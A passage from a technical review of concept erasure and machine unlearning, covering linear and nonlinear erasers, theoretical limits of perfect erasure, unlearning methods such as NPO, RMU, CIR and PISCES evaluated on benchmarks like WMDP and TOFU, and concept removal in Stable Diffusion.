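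The court summaries were a favourable case because the same decisions exist in each language, so the language probably reveals little about the content. Fan and colleagues derive the benefit by assuming that language and content are uncorrelated, and they warn that the projection can distort the content when they are correlated. They also applied the fitted erasers to a standard set of retrieval tasks and found no loss of performance, which is reassuring about general quality. Anyone who needs to identify a document's language would still want the original vectors.

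### Hiding the concept from nonlinear readers

Two groups can have equal means and still be easy for a neural network to tell apart. For example, one group's values might all lie near zero while the other's are split between large positive and large negative numbers. With LEACE applied to the celebrity photographs, linear attackers averaged an AUROC of only 0.538 to 0.554 on new images, depending on the vision model, but small neural networks still reached 0.863 to 0.903.

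Careless linear erasure can even make a concept easier to find. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes an implementation of LEACE, warns that this can happen with a variant that uses each example's true label. Suppose a vector has one entry, which is 1 for 75% of women and 25% of men and 0 for everyone else, so it only hints at gender. Subtracting each group's mean turns the women's values into 0.25 and −0.75, and the men's into 0.75 and −0.25. Both groups now average zero, which defeats every linear classifier, but each value belongs to only one gender. He et al. saw a similar effect when they subtracted group differences this way from vectors representing medical images. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the method raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unaltered vectors.

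Nonlinear erasers try to remove these remaining patterns. MANCE, which Avitan and colleagues published in July 2026, starts from the idea that natural inputs produce vectors in only a small part of the available space. They picture this region as a manifold, a surface that may curve but looks flat from close up, as the Earth does. An edit that pushes a vector off the surface produces something no natural input would, and may damage other concepts along the way. MANCE therefore tries to keep each edit on the surface. For each vector it does the following:

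1. It finds the nearest vectors from unedited inputs and works out the main directions in which they vary. These directions approximate the surface nearby.
2. It takes a neural network trained to predict the concept and computes which small change to the vector would alter the prediction most. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along the surface, and gives more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary widely.
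3. It reduces the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving the vector no further than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

MANCE then repeats the process, and every eight rounds it trains a new network on the edited vectors, because removing the easiest clue to the concept may expose others.

Avitan and colleagues ran 119 tests. Thirty-nine used text, with three target concepts in each of 13 language models, and 80 used photographs. They limited how much accuracy could fall on a label they wanted to keep, such as profession when the target was gender. Within that limit, they measured how much more accurately a newly trained network could predict the target than a guess that always named the most common value. On the text tests, with a limit of three percentage points, the network beat that guess by an average of 19 points after LEACE alone. The best version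 of MANCE, which begins with LEACE and a second linear step, reduced that margin to 0.1 points and stayed within the limit in 37 of the 39 tests.

A version that could move vectors in any direction left 9.8 points at the same limit, and stayed within it in only 30 tests. Avitan and colleagues credit the difference to the manifold. However, this version also lacked MANCE's cap on each vector's movement and used one step size for all vectors, so some of the benefit may have come from the cap. Avitan and colleagues also chose the best stopping round using the same test data on which they report results, which somewhat inflates the results of any method that works in rounds.

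In the photograph experiments, the results depended heavily on which labels were to be kept. For each of 40 target attributes, Avitan and colleagues tried to protect either the five attributes most correlated with it or the five least correlated. For the target "male", the most correlated attributes included lipstick and heavy makeup. The same eraser, MANCE, could stay within a one-point limit for 39 of the 40 targets when protecting weakly correlated attributes, but for only 19 when protecting strongly correlated ones. The extra damage could come from the dependence between attributes in the data or from the shared storage that tends to accompany it, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

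In October 2026, Simai and colleagues instead trained an encoder, a network that turns each original vector into an erased one. They trained it together with a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original from the erased vector and the concept's true value. Because the decoder receives the applicant's gender separately, the erased vector only needs to supply the rest of the information. A second term in the training objective penalises any statistical dependence between the erased vector and gender, including nonlinear dependence.

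If the reconstruction is perfect and the erased vector is independent of the concept, the vector provably retains as much information about the original as any independent vector could. Actual training only approximates those two conditions. After the new method erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies, other networks could predict gender about 56% of the time, close to chance, and profession about 74%. At a similar level of gender accuracy, the two versions of Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, left profession accuracy at only about 56% and 61%. At least 13 points of the profession accuracy lost with Obliviator were therefore due to its imprecision. The new method was less thorough on vectors from a Llama model, where gender remained predictable about 63% of the time.

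The simulation in which Simai and colleagues varied the dependence also shows which other information the eraser removes. Each vector encoded three independent quantities and a four-valued concept that depended on the first quantity to varying degrees. At every level of dependence, a network trained on the erased vectors could predict the concept no better than chance, and the second and third quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable. Only the first became harder to recover, and most of it survived even when its correlation with the score that determined the concept was 0.5.

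### What perfect erasure has to destroy

Perfect erasure means that I(Z;A) = 0, so no method, linear or nonlinear, can recover any information about the concept A from the erased vector Z. The bound I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A) then limits how much information Z keeps about the original vector X. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives this bound for an eraser that takes X but not A as input, assuming that there are finitely many possible vectors and concept values, that there are more vectors than values, and that each vector belongs to only one value.

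Under these assumptions, each vector belongs to a single concept value, so X determines A and the ceiling, H(X|A), equals H(X) − H(A). A perfect eraser must therefore remove at least as many bits as the concept contains, which is one bit for a gender label split evenly between two values.

Four equally common vectors, two from women and two from men, contain two bits of information. An eraser can map one woman's vector and one man's vector to one output, and the remaining two to another. The output no longer reveals gender but still distinguishes between the two vectors within each gender. One bit therefore survives, which is the most an eraser can keep while removing gender completely.

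This pairing needs the two groups to have the same set of probabilities. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* concludes that the ceiling is out of reach when they differ. That is correct for an eraser that always gives the same output for the same vector, but an eraser that makes random choices can still reach it. Suppose the women's two vectors are equally common and the men's are split 90% to 10%. The eraser uses three outputs, and arranges for them to occur 50%, 40% and 10% of the time in both groups:

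| Original vector | Share of its group | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, first vector | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Woman, second vector | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Man, first vector | 90% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Man, second vector | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The output gives no information about gender, because each possible output is equally likely for women and men. But anyone who also knows the gender can recover the original vector from it, which is the condition for reaching the ceiling.

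Both constructions require the developer to know the probability of every possible vector. In experiments on small artificial data sets, the paper's eraser reached the upper limit when the two groups' probabilities matched. For real vectors with thousands of entries, it had to estimate the probabilities from samples. On vectors for online comments, it hid religion better than earlier nonlinear methods did and kept a similar amount of other information.

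A developer who tolerates some leakage can retain more information. If the erased vector keeps u bits about the original, and u exceeds the ceiling H(X|A), then the vector must leak at least u − H(X|A) bits about the concept.

### A floor on the damage to one label

The ceiling concerns all the information in a vector, but a developer usually cares about one particular label. Suppose concept A is a fair coin flip and the label Y that the developer wants to predict matches A 90% of the time, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Then any predictor independent of A can be at most 60% accurate on Y.

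The reason lies in the base rates, the shares of each group for which Y is 1. They are 90% when A is 1 and 10% when A is 0. A predictor independent of A must answer "1" equally often in both groups, at some rate q. In the group where the true share is 90%, it must be wrong at least |0.9 − q| of the time, because every answer too many or too few is an error. In the other group it must be wrong at least |q − 0.1| of the time. The groups are equally large, so

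average error ≥ ½(|0.9 − q| + |q − 0.1|) ≥ ½ × 0.8 = 0.4.

The last step holds because q cannot be close to both 0.9 and 0.1. The two distances always add up to at least 0.8.

An eraser can reach this limit, as an example with 100 cases in each group shows. The group where A is 1 has 90 cases with Y = 1 and 10 with Y = 0, and the other group has the reverse. In each group, the eraser reveals Y for ten cases with Y = 1 and ten with Y = 0, and replaces the other 80 vectors with a blank. Both groups now look the same. A predictor gets the 20 revealed cases in each group right and, averaged over the two groups, half of the 80 blanks, for 60 out of 100.

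The same calculation gives a ceiling for any level of agreement between Y and A:

| How often Y equals A | Gap in base rates | Highest possible accuracy on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 100% |
| 60% | 20 points | 90% |
| 75% | 50 points | 75% |
| 90% | 80 points | 60% |
| 100% | 100 points | 50% |

When the attribute and the task label agree 50% of the time, they are independent, and perfect erasure need not reduce accuracy. At 90% agreement, accuracy must fall from 100% to 60% if the developer requires the representation to be completely independent of the attribute.

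Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a representation is independent of group membership, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the gap between their base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that gap or more.

When one group is small, a developer who checks only overall accuracy can miss almost all of this harm. In the chest radiographs, the gap was 77 points, but only 7.4% of the images contained a tube. The lowest possible overall error for a perfectly erased diagnosis is the smaller group's share times the gap, or about 5.7%. A predictor could therefore be 94% accurate overall, but only by misdiagnosing about 77% of the patients with tubes.

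Fairness does not always require independence. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups. A perfect predictor satisfies this even when the base rates differ, because it makes no errors in either group. TC-LEACE makes a similar change for privacy by permitting any information that the diagnosis reveals. Requirements like these remove the error floor, but the prediction still carries information about the concept.

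## Unlearning knowledge by changing the weights

An eraser such as LEACE suits a firm that only needs vectors. The biology tutor's developer needs a model that answers students, and anyone who downloads the weights could run the model without the eraser. Unlearning avoids this problem by changing the weights. A low test score on the unlearned topic does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because more training or a different prompt may bring it back.

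### Gradient ascent and its bounded form

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights so that the correct next token becomes more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, gradient ascent changes the weights to minimise

L = average of log p over the forget set.

This loss has no lowest value. Cutting p from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers it by 2.3, and so does cutting p from 0.0005 to 0.00005. Training therefore pushes down the probability of an answer the model has already forgotten at least as hard as that of one it still knows, and every update changes weights that the model also uses for other subjects.

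Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat using TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They trained the model on all the authors, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The model's general ability soon collapsed and its answers turned into gibberish. Even the forgetting got worse after a brief improvement, since the goal was a model that behaves as if it had never read about those authors, and such a model would still write coherent sentences.

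Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer:

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β).

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient on each example is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

At the start p equals p₀, so w is 1 and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 1, once p has fallen to a hundredth of p₀, w is about 0.02 and the push has almost stopped. A smaller β makes the push fade more slowly, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance the weights travel grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The weights still drift, so a developer can't leave NPO running indefinitely either.

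When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with training on a retain set passed the researchers' test of forgetting while keeping most of the model's general ability. A model passes if its behaviour on the forgotten authors is statistically indistinguishable from that of a model that was never trained on them. Training on the retain set also improved the forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

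Much of the damage from gradient ascent therefore came from the shape of its loss function. But TOFU tests the removal of facts about fictional writers that the researchers had only just taught the model, and Chew and colleagues found such facts easier to remove than knowledge from the original training.

### RMU and the hazardous-knowledge test

RMU works on the activations inside the model instead of on the probability of an answer. The developer picks a layer, a random direction u and a length c, and trains the model to minimise

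L = average of ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here h is the layer's activation in the model being trained and h₀ is its activation in the original model. The first term pulls the activations for forget-set text x_f towards one meaningless point, so the later layers have nothing they can use to work out an answer. The second term keeps the activations for retain-set text x_r where they were, and α sets the importance of this term. Each term reaches its minimum of zero when the activations arrive at their targets, so training has no reason to keep moving them. Only the chosen layer and the two before it need to change.

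*The WMDP Benchmark* introduced both the method and its test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid spreading dangerous information, the researchers left out the most hazardous material and asked about closely related knowledge. They also withheld 122 sensitive biology questions. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones.

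The first release, in March 2024, used an earlier version of the method called CUT. It moved activations along a direction computed from the difference between the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic, where RMU uses a random direction. In announcing *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote that CUT brought WMDP scores down to random chance while leaving MMLU accuracy "nearly untouched". Scores on individual subjects were less reassuring. These are the results for CUT on two open models, where guessing gives 25%:

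| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| All of MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
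| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |

Both models lost essentially all their measurable virology knowledge. The larger one also lost 38 points in computer security and 15 in college computer science, though its overall MMLU score fell only 3.9 points. RMU produced the same pattern.

CUT was nevertheless far more selective than the other methods tested. LLMU, for example, lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by 13 points and still left its accuracy on hazardous biology at 59.5%.

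The damage also depended on which subject was removed. In a separate WMDP test on Zephyr-7B, using RMU to remove international and professional law cut accuracy on those subjects from 56.7% to 27.8%. Accuracy on jurisprudence, which was meant to be kept, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics cut accuracy on it by a similar amount, from 60.2% to 27.3%, but econometrics lost only 4.4 points. An imprecise algorithm would not by itself explain why jurisprudence lost about eight times as much as econometrics. Jurisprudence and professional law probably draw on much of the same knowledge, while a student can answer many econometrics questions with statistics alone.

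The researchers had collected harmless, general biology papers for the retain set to prevent the loss of virology knowledge, but they found that the method worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set. Text on similar subjects tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. *What Should LLMs Forget* nevertheless proposes training more often on the retained examples closest to the forget set, because unlearning damages the model's performance on those most. With a crude method, a developer may have to choose between removing the target knowledge thoroughly and protecting related knowledge.

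*SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long keyword from each correct answer appeared anywhere in the WMDP forget set. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of those matches were coincidences. Removing exactly the knowledge in the forget set would therefore leave many cybersecurity questions answerable. A method that lowers the cybersecurity score to chance may have also damaged the model's general knowledge of computing.

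### Taking the shared part out of the update

Unlearning one fact can disturb another because both rely on some of the same knowledge. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) explain that a model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by forgetting the fact itself, but also by forgetting what "capital" means or that a name should come next. They compared the weight changes involved and estimated that unlearning the Paris fact also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

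Removing one concept can damage other output because of how training updates the weights. For each layer, training multiplies the activation entering the layer by a gradient, which measures how changes in the layer's output would affect the loss. This update changes the layer's output on any other input in proportion to the dot product of that input's activation and the activation used to compute the update.

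Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation is (3, 1, 0) for the Paris sentence and (3, 0, 1) for the Madrid sentence, where the first entry represents what the sentences have in common. The dot product of the Paris activation with itself is 10, and with the Madrid activation it is 9, so an update meant for the Paris sentence affects the Madrid sentence 90% as much. If the developer first sets the shared entry to zero and computes the update from (0, 1, 0), the products become 1 and 0, so the update still affects the Paris sentence but no longer affects the Madrid one.

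CIR does this with directions instead of single entries, because superposition spreads each feature over many entries. It treats whatever is common across many texts as irrelevant to the fact being removed. Before each update, it subtracts from the activations their mean and the 24 directions in which they vary most, and it does the same for the gradients with 36 directions. The model still uses these directions, but the update doesn't act on them. The loss pushes the output of certain layers away from its original direction until none of it points that way.

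Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B. Their final evaluation used 112 biology questions and 165 cybersecurity questions selected from WMDP. They stopped the unlearning when the model's loss on general Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, two older methods lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by at most one percentage point, so Sondej and Yang raised the limit to 3% for those methods.

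The researchers then retrained each model on related facts to see how much knowledge came back. The drop in accuracy that remained on biology was 80 times as large with CIR as with the better of the older methods, and on cybersecurity it was 30 times as large. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points, so the older method's remaining drop on biology was at most 1.25 points. The ratios are large partly because the older methods had so little lasting effect.

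This is strong evidence of imprecision, because it compares the methods at the same small amount of general damage. But the task was narrower than the original one, because Sondej and Yang targeted a few hundred known facts, using a forget set of three sentences written for each test question. The WMDP researchers deliberately avoided using the test questions and drew on papers and code that covered whole fields. General Wikipedia text is also a poor test for damage to related knowledge, since a model could lose much of its virology and still predict most of Wikipedia well.

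Others have made similar changes to RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing RMU's loss, mainly to make the forgetting harder to reverse. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU's random direction as unselective, and mainly changes the activation entries that matter for the forget set.

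### Projecting the forget gradient away from the retain gradients

A developer can also compute the full update and then remove the part that would harm retained examples. Let g be the gradient for forgetting and r the gradient of the loss on one retained example. The corrected gradient is

g′ = g − [(g·r)/(r·r)] r.

For example, if g is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then g′ is (0, 4). A small step along g′ still changes the loss on the forget set but barely changes the loss on the retained example.

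Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, extend this to many retained examples by removing every component of g that a combination of those examples' gradients could produce. They prove that, for very small steps, an update leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged exactly when it is perpendicular to all of those gradients. (Their definition of "perpendicular" accounts for how the training algorithm scales its steps.) They measure entanglement by the size of the removed component. If g is itself a combination of the retained examples' gradients, projection removes all of it, and no small step can forget the target without affecting some retained example.

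The guarantee holds only for infinitely small steps, and real steps are larger. The method also estimates the retain gradients from a small batch, so it does not protect knowledge that the batch does not represent.

Zhou and colleagues added the projection to SimNPO, a variant of NPO. On TOFU, it improved forgetting by up to 62% and retention by up to 31%, as scored by how readily the model reproduces a text. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it lowered hazardous accuracy by only 0.36%, without lowering the MMLU score. This difference would be expected if the knowledge WMDP tests, which comes from the original training, is more entangled than the facts newly added for TOFU. It could also reflect the weak match between the cybersecurity questions and their forget set.

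Sondej and Yang also doubt that filtering the finished update is enough. While removing the fact that Paris is the capital of France, they tried to protect the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used a third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to decide which weights to leave alone, although no retained example perfectly predicts the damage to another. When they masked individual weights, the damage to the Madrid fact was still 33% of the intended effect on a rephrased version of the Paris fact. Masking whole rows and columns, which correspond to entries of the activations and gradients, reduced this to 5%.

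### Retained examples that resemble the forget set

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, the source of the aquarium-fish example, divides the retain set into adjacent examples, such as pictures of other fish, and remote ones. It handles the two groups at different stages.

1. The method raises the loss on the forget set while holding the average loss on the remote examples at its original value. A penalty grows automatically whenever that average drifts. The adjacent examples play no part yet, because their gradients conflict with those of the forget set, and accuracy on them usually falls.
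2. The method trains the model on the adjacent examples to restore that accuracy. It projects each update away from the gradients of the forget set and of the remote examples, so that the recovery does not undo the first stage.

Ordinary projection was inadequate for the second stage. The average loss on the forget set stayed level, as intended, but the model steadily began to recognise the forgotten images again. Training on the other fish lowered the loss on the aquarium fish that most resembled them, while the loss on less similar ones rose and kept the average the same. For example, if three forgotten images each have a loss of 3 and their losses change to 0.1, 4 and 4.9, the average is still 3, but the model now recognises the first image with confidence.

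The method therefore also penalises changes in the distribution of losses, measured by the Wasserstein-2 distance. To calculate it, the method sorts the losses from before and after unlearning, pairs them in order, and takes the square root of the average squared difference. In this example the distance is about 2.1, although the average loss has not changed. With this penalty, the method could remove knowledge of the aquarium fish and keep knowledge of the other fish.

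However, the aquarium-fish test used an image classifier, where the developer can list every adjacent class. There is no such list of topics adjacent to hazardous biology, and the second stage can repair only the topics the developer includes.

### Editing features in the weights

All the methods so far train on examples. PISCES, which Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, looks for the concept in the weights and edits it there. It works on MLP layers, the parts of a language model that seem to hold much of its factual knowledge. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in the weights:

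output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The input determines each a, while the vectors v stay the same. A single v often contributes to several unrelated concepts, so deleting it would damage all of them. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each v as a combination of features. It selects the features that promote words related to the target, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter, and a person checks the selection. PISCES then sets those features to negative values and rebuilds the vector. Rebuilding a vector introduces small errors, so PISCES edits only the vectors in which the target features are strong.

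Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed 11 concepts, one at a time, from two models. They compared PISCES with RMU and ELM, another method that relies on further training, and tried 100 settings of each method. Other questions covered subjects similar to the target, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target was Harry Potter. The table gives average accuracy as a share of the original model's.

| Model | Method | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU |
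|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% |

On Gemma, ELM and PISCES removed almost the same amount of the target concept, but ELM lost 46% of the accuracy on similar subjects and PISCES lost 16%, so about 30 points of ELM's damage were avoidable. PISCES's advantage over RMU is less certain, because their margins of error for similar subjects overlap on Gemma and the two methods are practically tied on Llama.

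PISCES also depends on the dictionary of features. It worked best for concepts with clear features of their own, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium, which lacked them. Removing a concept tended to lower MMLU accuracy more when it required editing more features, probably because the rebuilding errors add up. A better dictionary might reduce both problems.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argued in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that methods confined to the MLP layers miss part of the knowledge and have to make harsher edits to compensate. Before the first layer, a language model looks up a stored vector, or embedding, for each token. The embedding for "Hogwarts" already carries information about Harry Potter. Their method, EMBER, approximates each embedding as a sum of shared features, with each feature used by only a few tokens. It then subtracts the features related to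 the target concept from the embeddings of tokens that appear only in text about that concept. These tokens make up at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with existing methods and removed 18 concepts from the same two models. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma's accuracy after RMU alone was 43.4% on the target concept and 72.4% on similar subjects. With EMBER added, it was 29.9% on the target and 80.8% on similar subjects. Since the combination removed more of the target knowledge with less damage to similar subjects, some of the damage from RMU alone must have been avoidable.

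The comparison was less clear when the models had to write their own answers. Adding EMBER raised accuracy on similar subjects from 46.0% to 63.8%, but accuracy on the target also rose, from 7.3% to 12.0%, so some of the apparent improvement may come from weaker removal. The form of the question also matters a lot, since the same RMU models were far worse at writing answers about similar subjects than at choosing them from a list.

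### Entities that share directions

Better editing reduces the damage, but it doesn't show how the damage spread from one concept to another. In November 2026, Li, Zhu and colleagues tested in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* whether a model loses knowledge about named entities together when their representations overlap.

The researchers inserted each entity's name into a fixed set of prompts and averaged the model's activations for the name at every layer. Activations in language models tend to point in broadly the same direction whatever the text, so the researchers first whitened them, as LEACE does, to remove this similarity. They counted two entities as overlapping if the cosine similarity of their vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) reached 0.9 in at least one layer.

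The researchers then used gradient ascent or NPO to unlearn one group of entities in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Another model graded answers about what each entity is, what category it belongs to and what people associate it with, on a scale from 0 to 1. The entities covered general facts, medical terms and social groups.

Scores fell by an average of 0.331 for entities that overlapped with the unlearned ones but were not themselves targets. Scores for unrelated entities fell by 0.082. When the researchers instead unlearned the same number of randomly chosen entities, scores for the overlapping group fell by only 0.052, so the number of entities removed cannot account for the loss. The overlapping group's scores fell more in Llama (by 0.33 to 0.57, depending on the kind of entity and the method) than in Qwen (by 0.15 to 0.36).

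This supports the idea that damage spreads through shared directions. However, it does not isolate the effect of superposition, because the random entities differed from the selected ones in more than overlap. They may have been less similar in meaning, and the researchers did not check that the model forgot both groups equally well. Gradient ascent and NPO also don't try to separate an entity from its neighbours, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how much damage a more selective method would cause.

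The researchers retrained the models to restore the damaged entities while keeping the unlearned ones suppressed, which gives some indication of how separable the two groups were. For general facts in Llama after gradient ascent, the damaged group's score recovered from 0.498 to 0.800, close to its original 0.842. But the unlearned group's score also rose, from 0.377 to 0.590, which reversed nearly half of the removal. For medical terms in Qwen, the damaged group's score recovered from 0.683 to 0.848 and the unlearned group's score did not rise, though unlearning had lowered it by only 0.11.

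### Whether better methods explain the falling damage

The reported damage has fallen a lot since 2024, and better methods certainly account for some of the fall. NPO, CIR and PISCES each did less damage than an older method on the same model and target, so the older method must have caused the extra damage.

The damage has fallen partly because the tasks have changed, not only because the methods have become more precise. RMU destroyed Zephyr-7B's knowledge of virology when the target was hazardous biology in general. When RMU was used to remove a single concept from Llama-3.1-8B, with a Wikipedia article as the forget set and 100 settings to choose from, the model kept 86.7% of its original accuracy on similar subjects and 99.3% on MMLU. The models and questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but both results used RMU, so a new algorithm can't explain the improvement. Narrower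 targets and more careful tuning probably account for much of it.

Even the best results in the PISCES experiments showed a loss of 12% to 16% on similar subjects. Statistical dependence probably doesn't explain most of that loss, since answering a question about *The Lord of the Rings* doesn't require knowing about Harry Potter. The loss must come mainly from shared structure in the model or from remaining imprecision. The poor results for uranium suggest that imprecision contributes, because the autoencoder had not found a clean feature to remove for that concept. Virology is different, because some introductory questions may require the knowledge that the developer wants to remove.

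## Removing a concept from an image generator

Statistical dependence is often easier to rule out as a cause of damage in an image generator than in a virology tutor. A model does not need to be able to draw horses to draw donkeys, so if it can no longer draw donkeys after a developer removes horses, the likely cause is the way it stores the two animals or an imprecise removal method.

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of open text-to-image diffusion models. These models start from random noise. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current image and the model subtracts some of it, until an image remains. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns each word into a vector, and a cross-attention layer computes a key and a value from that vector. The layer also computes a query for each part of the image. Where a query matches the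 key for "horse", the layer adds more of the value for "horse" to that part. At every step the model also estimates the noise without the prompt, and it exaggerates the difference between the two estimates so that the image follows the prompt more closely.

### Three ways to remove a concept

Retraining the model without pictures of the target takes a lot of computation and may not work. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the 4,703 prompts of a benchmark for inappropriate images, and it produced 796 images with exposed body parts. Version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on filtered images, still produced 417. Developers therefore usually alter an existing model through a closed-form edit, fine-tuning or run-time filtering.

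A closed-form edit computes new weights with one formula instead of training. The best-known method is UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023). It replaces the matrices that turn word vectors into keys and values. Each new matrix should give the target word the same output as a replacement, such as an empty prompt, while keeping the outputs for a list of preserved words unchanged and staying close to the old matrix.

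If the list of preserved words is empty, it is easy to work out what happens to a neighbour. Let c be the vector for "horse", n the vector for "donkey", and λ the weight on staying close to the old matrix. The edit shifts the output for "donkey" by

(c·n)/(c·c + λ)

times the full difference between the replacement's output and the old output for "horse". With the invented values c·c = 1, c·n = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, "horse" moves 67% of the way to its replacement, and "donkey" shifts by 53% of the same difference. Adding "donkey" to the preserved words reduces the shift.

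Fine-tuning trains the model to avoid the concept. ESD, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, needs only the concept's name. It trains the edited model to give this noise estimate when the prompt names the concept:

ε₀(x) − η[ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x)].

Here ε₀ is the original model's estimate, x is the partly finished image, c is the concept's name and η sets the strength. The term in brackets is how much the name changes the estimate. Ordinary generation adds a multiple of that change, while ESD trains the model to subtract a multiple of it.

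The side effects depend on which weights ESD trains. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style by training only the cross-attention layers, other artists' styles barely changed, but the removal took effect only when a prompt named Van Gogh. Training the other layers removed aspects of his style from many other artists' images. This broader effect is suited to removing nudity, which often appears in images when the prompt does not mention it.

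STEREO is a more aggressive form of fine-tuning. It searches for artificial word vectors that bring the concept back, then trains the model to suppress everything those vectors share with the concept.

Run-time filtering intervenes while the model generates an image, without changing the weights. SAeUron, for example, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to the target concept and sets them to zero. Anyone who has the weights can skip this step.

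### Measuring how far concepts overlap

In September 2026, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argued in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that no method of any kind can remove an entangled concept thoroughly and leave its neighbours intact. They record the output of one cross-attention layer halfway through generation and average it over the image, so that each prompt gives one activation. The activations of all prompts that produce a horse form the horse region. They widen every region by a radius ρ and define the overlap coefficient of a target concept as

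κ = (volume of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover) / (volume of the target's region).

A κ of 0 means that the target shares nothing, and a κ of 1 means that it shares its whole region. Nobody can compute such volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions, so the researchers estimate κ from samples:

1. They run 50 prompts for the target. They run the same prompts, with only the concept word changed, for ten candidate neighbours and three unrelated concepts.
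2. They keep the candidates whose average activation is close to the target's.
3. They set the radius to the median distance between two of the target's own activations.
4. They count the share of the target's activations that have a neighbour's activation within that radius.

The estimate for horse is 0.81, so about four in five horse activations are as close to some activation for pony, donkey or another neighbour as horse activations typically are to each other. The estimates for cat, bear and dog are 0.77, 0.82 and 0.89. Castle has six neighbours, including palace and fortress, but its estimate is only 0.27.

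### The bound and its proof

Let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Let γ be an upper limit on how far the edit moves activations, on average, for prompts about other concepts. The theorem is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

L comes from the smoothness assumption that moving an activation by a distance d changes the probability that the model draws a given concept by at most L × d. The proof has three steps.

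1. A prompt that reliably drew a horse may now draw one with probability at most ε. Its probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so its activation has moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the horse region. The proof assumes that at least the same fraction of prompts about other concepts have activations there, and that those activations must move just as far.
3. The average movement for other concepts is therefore at least κ(1 − ε)/L, and γ cannot be smaller than that.

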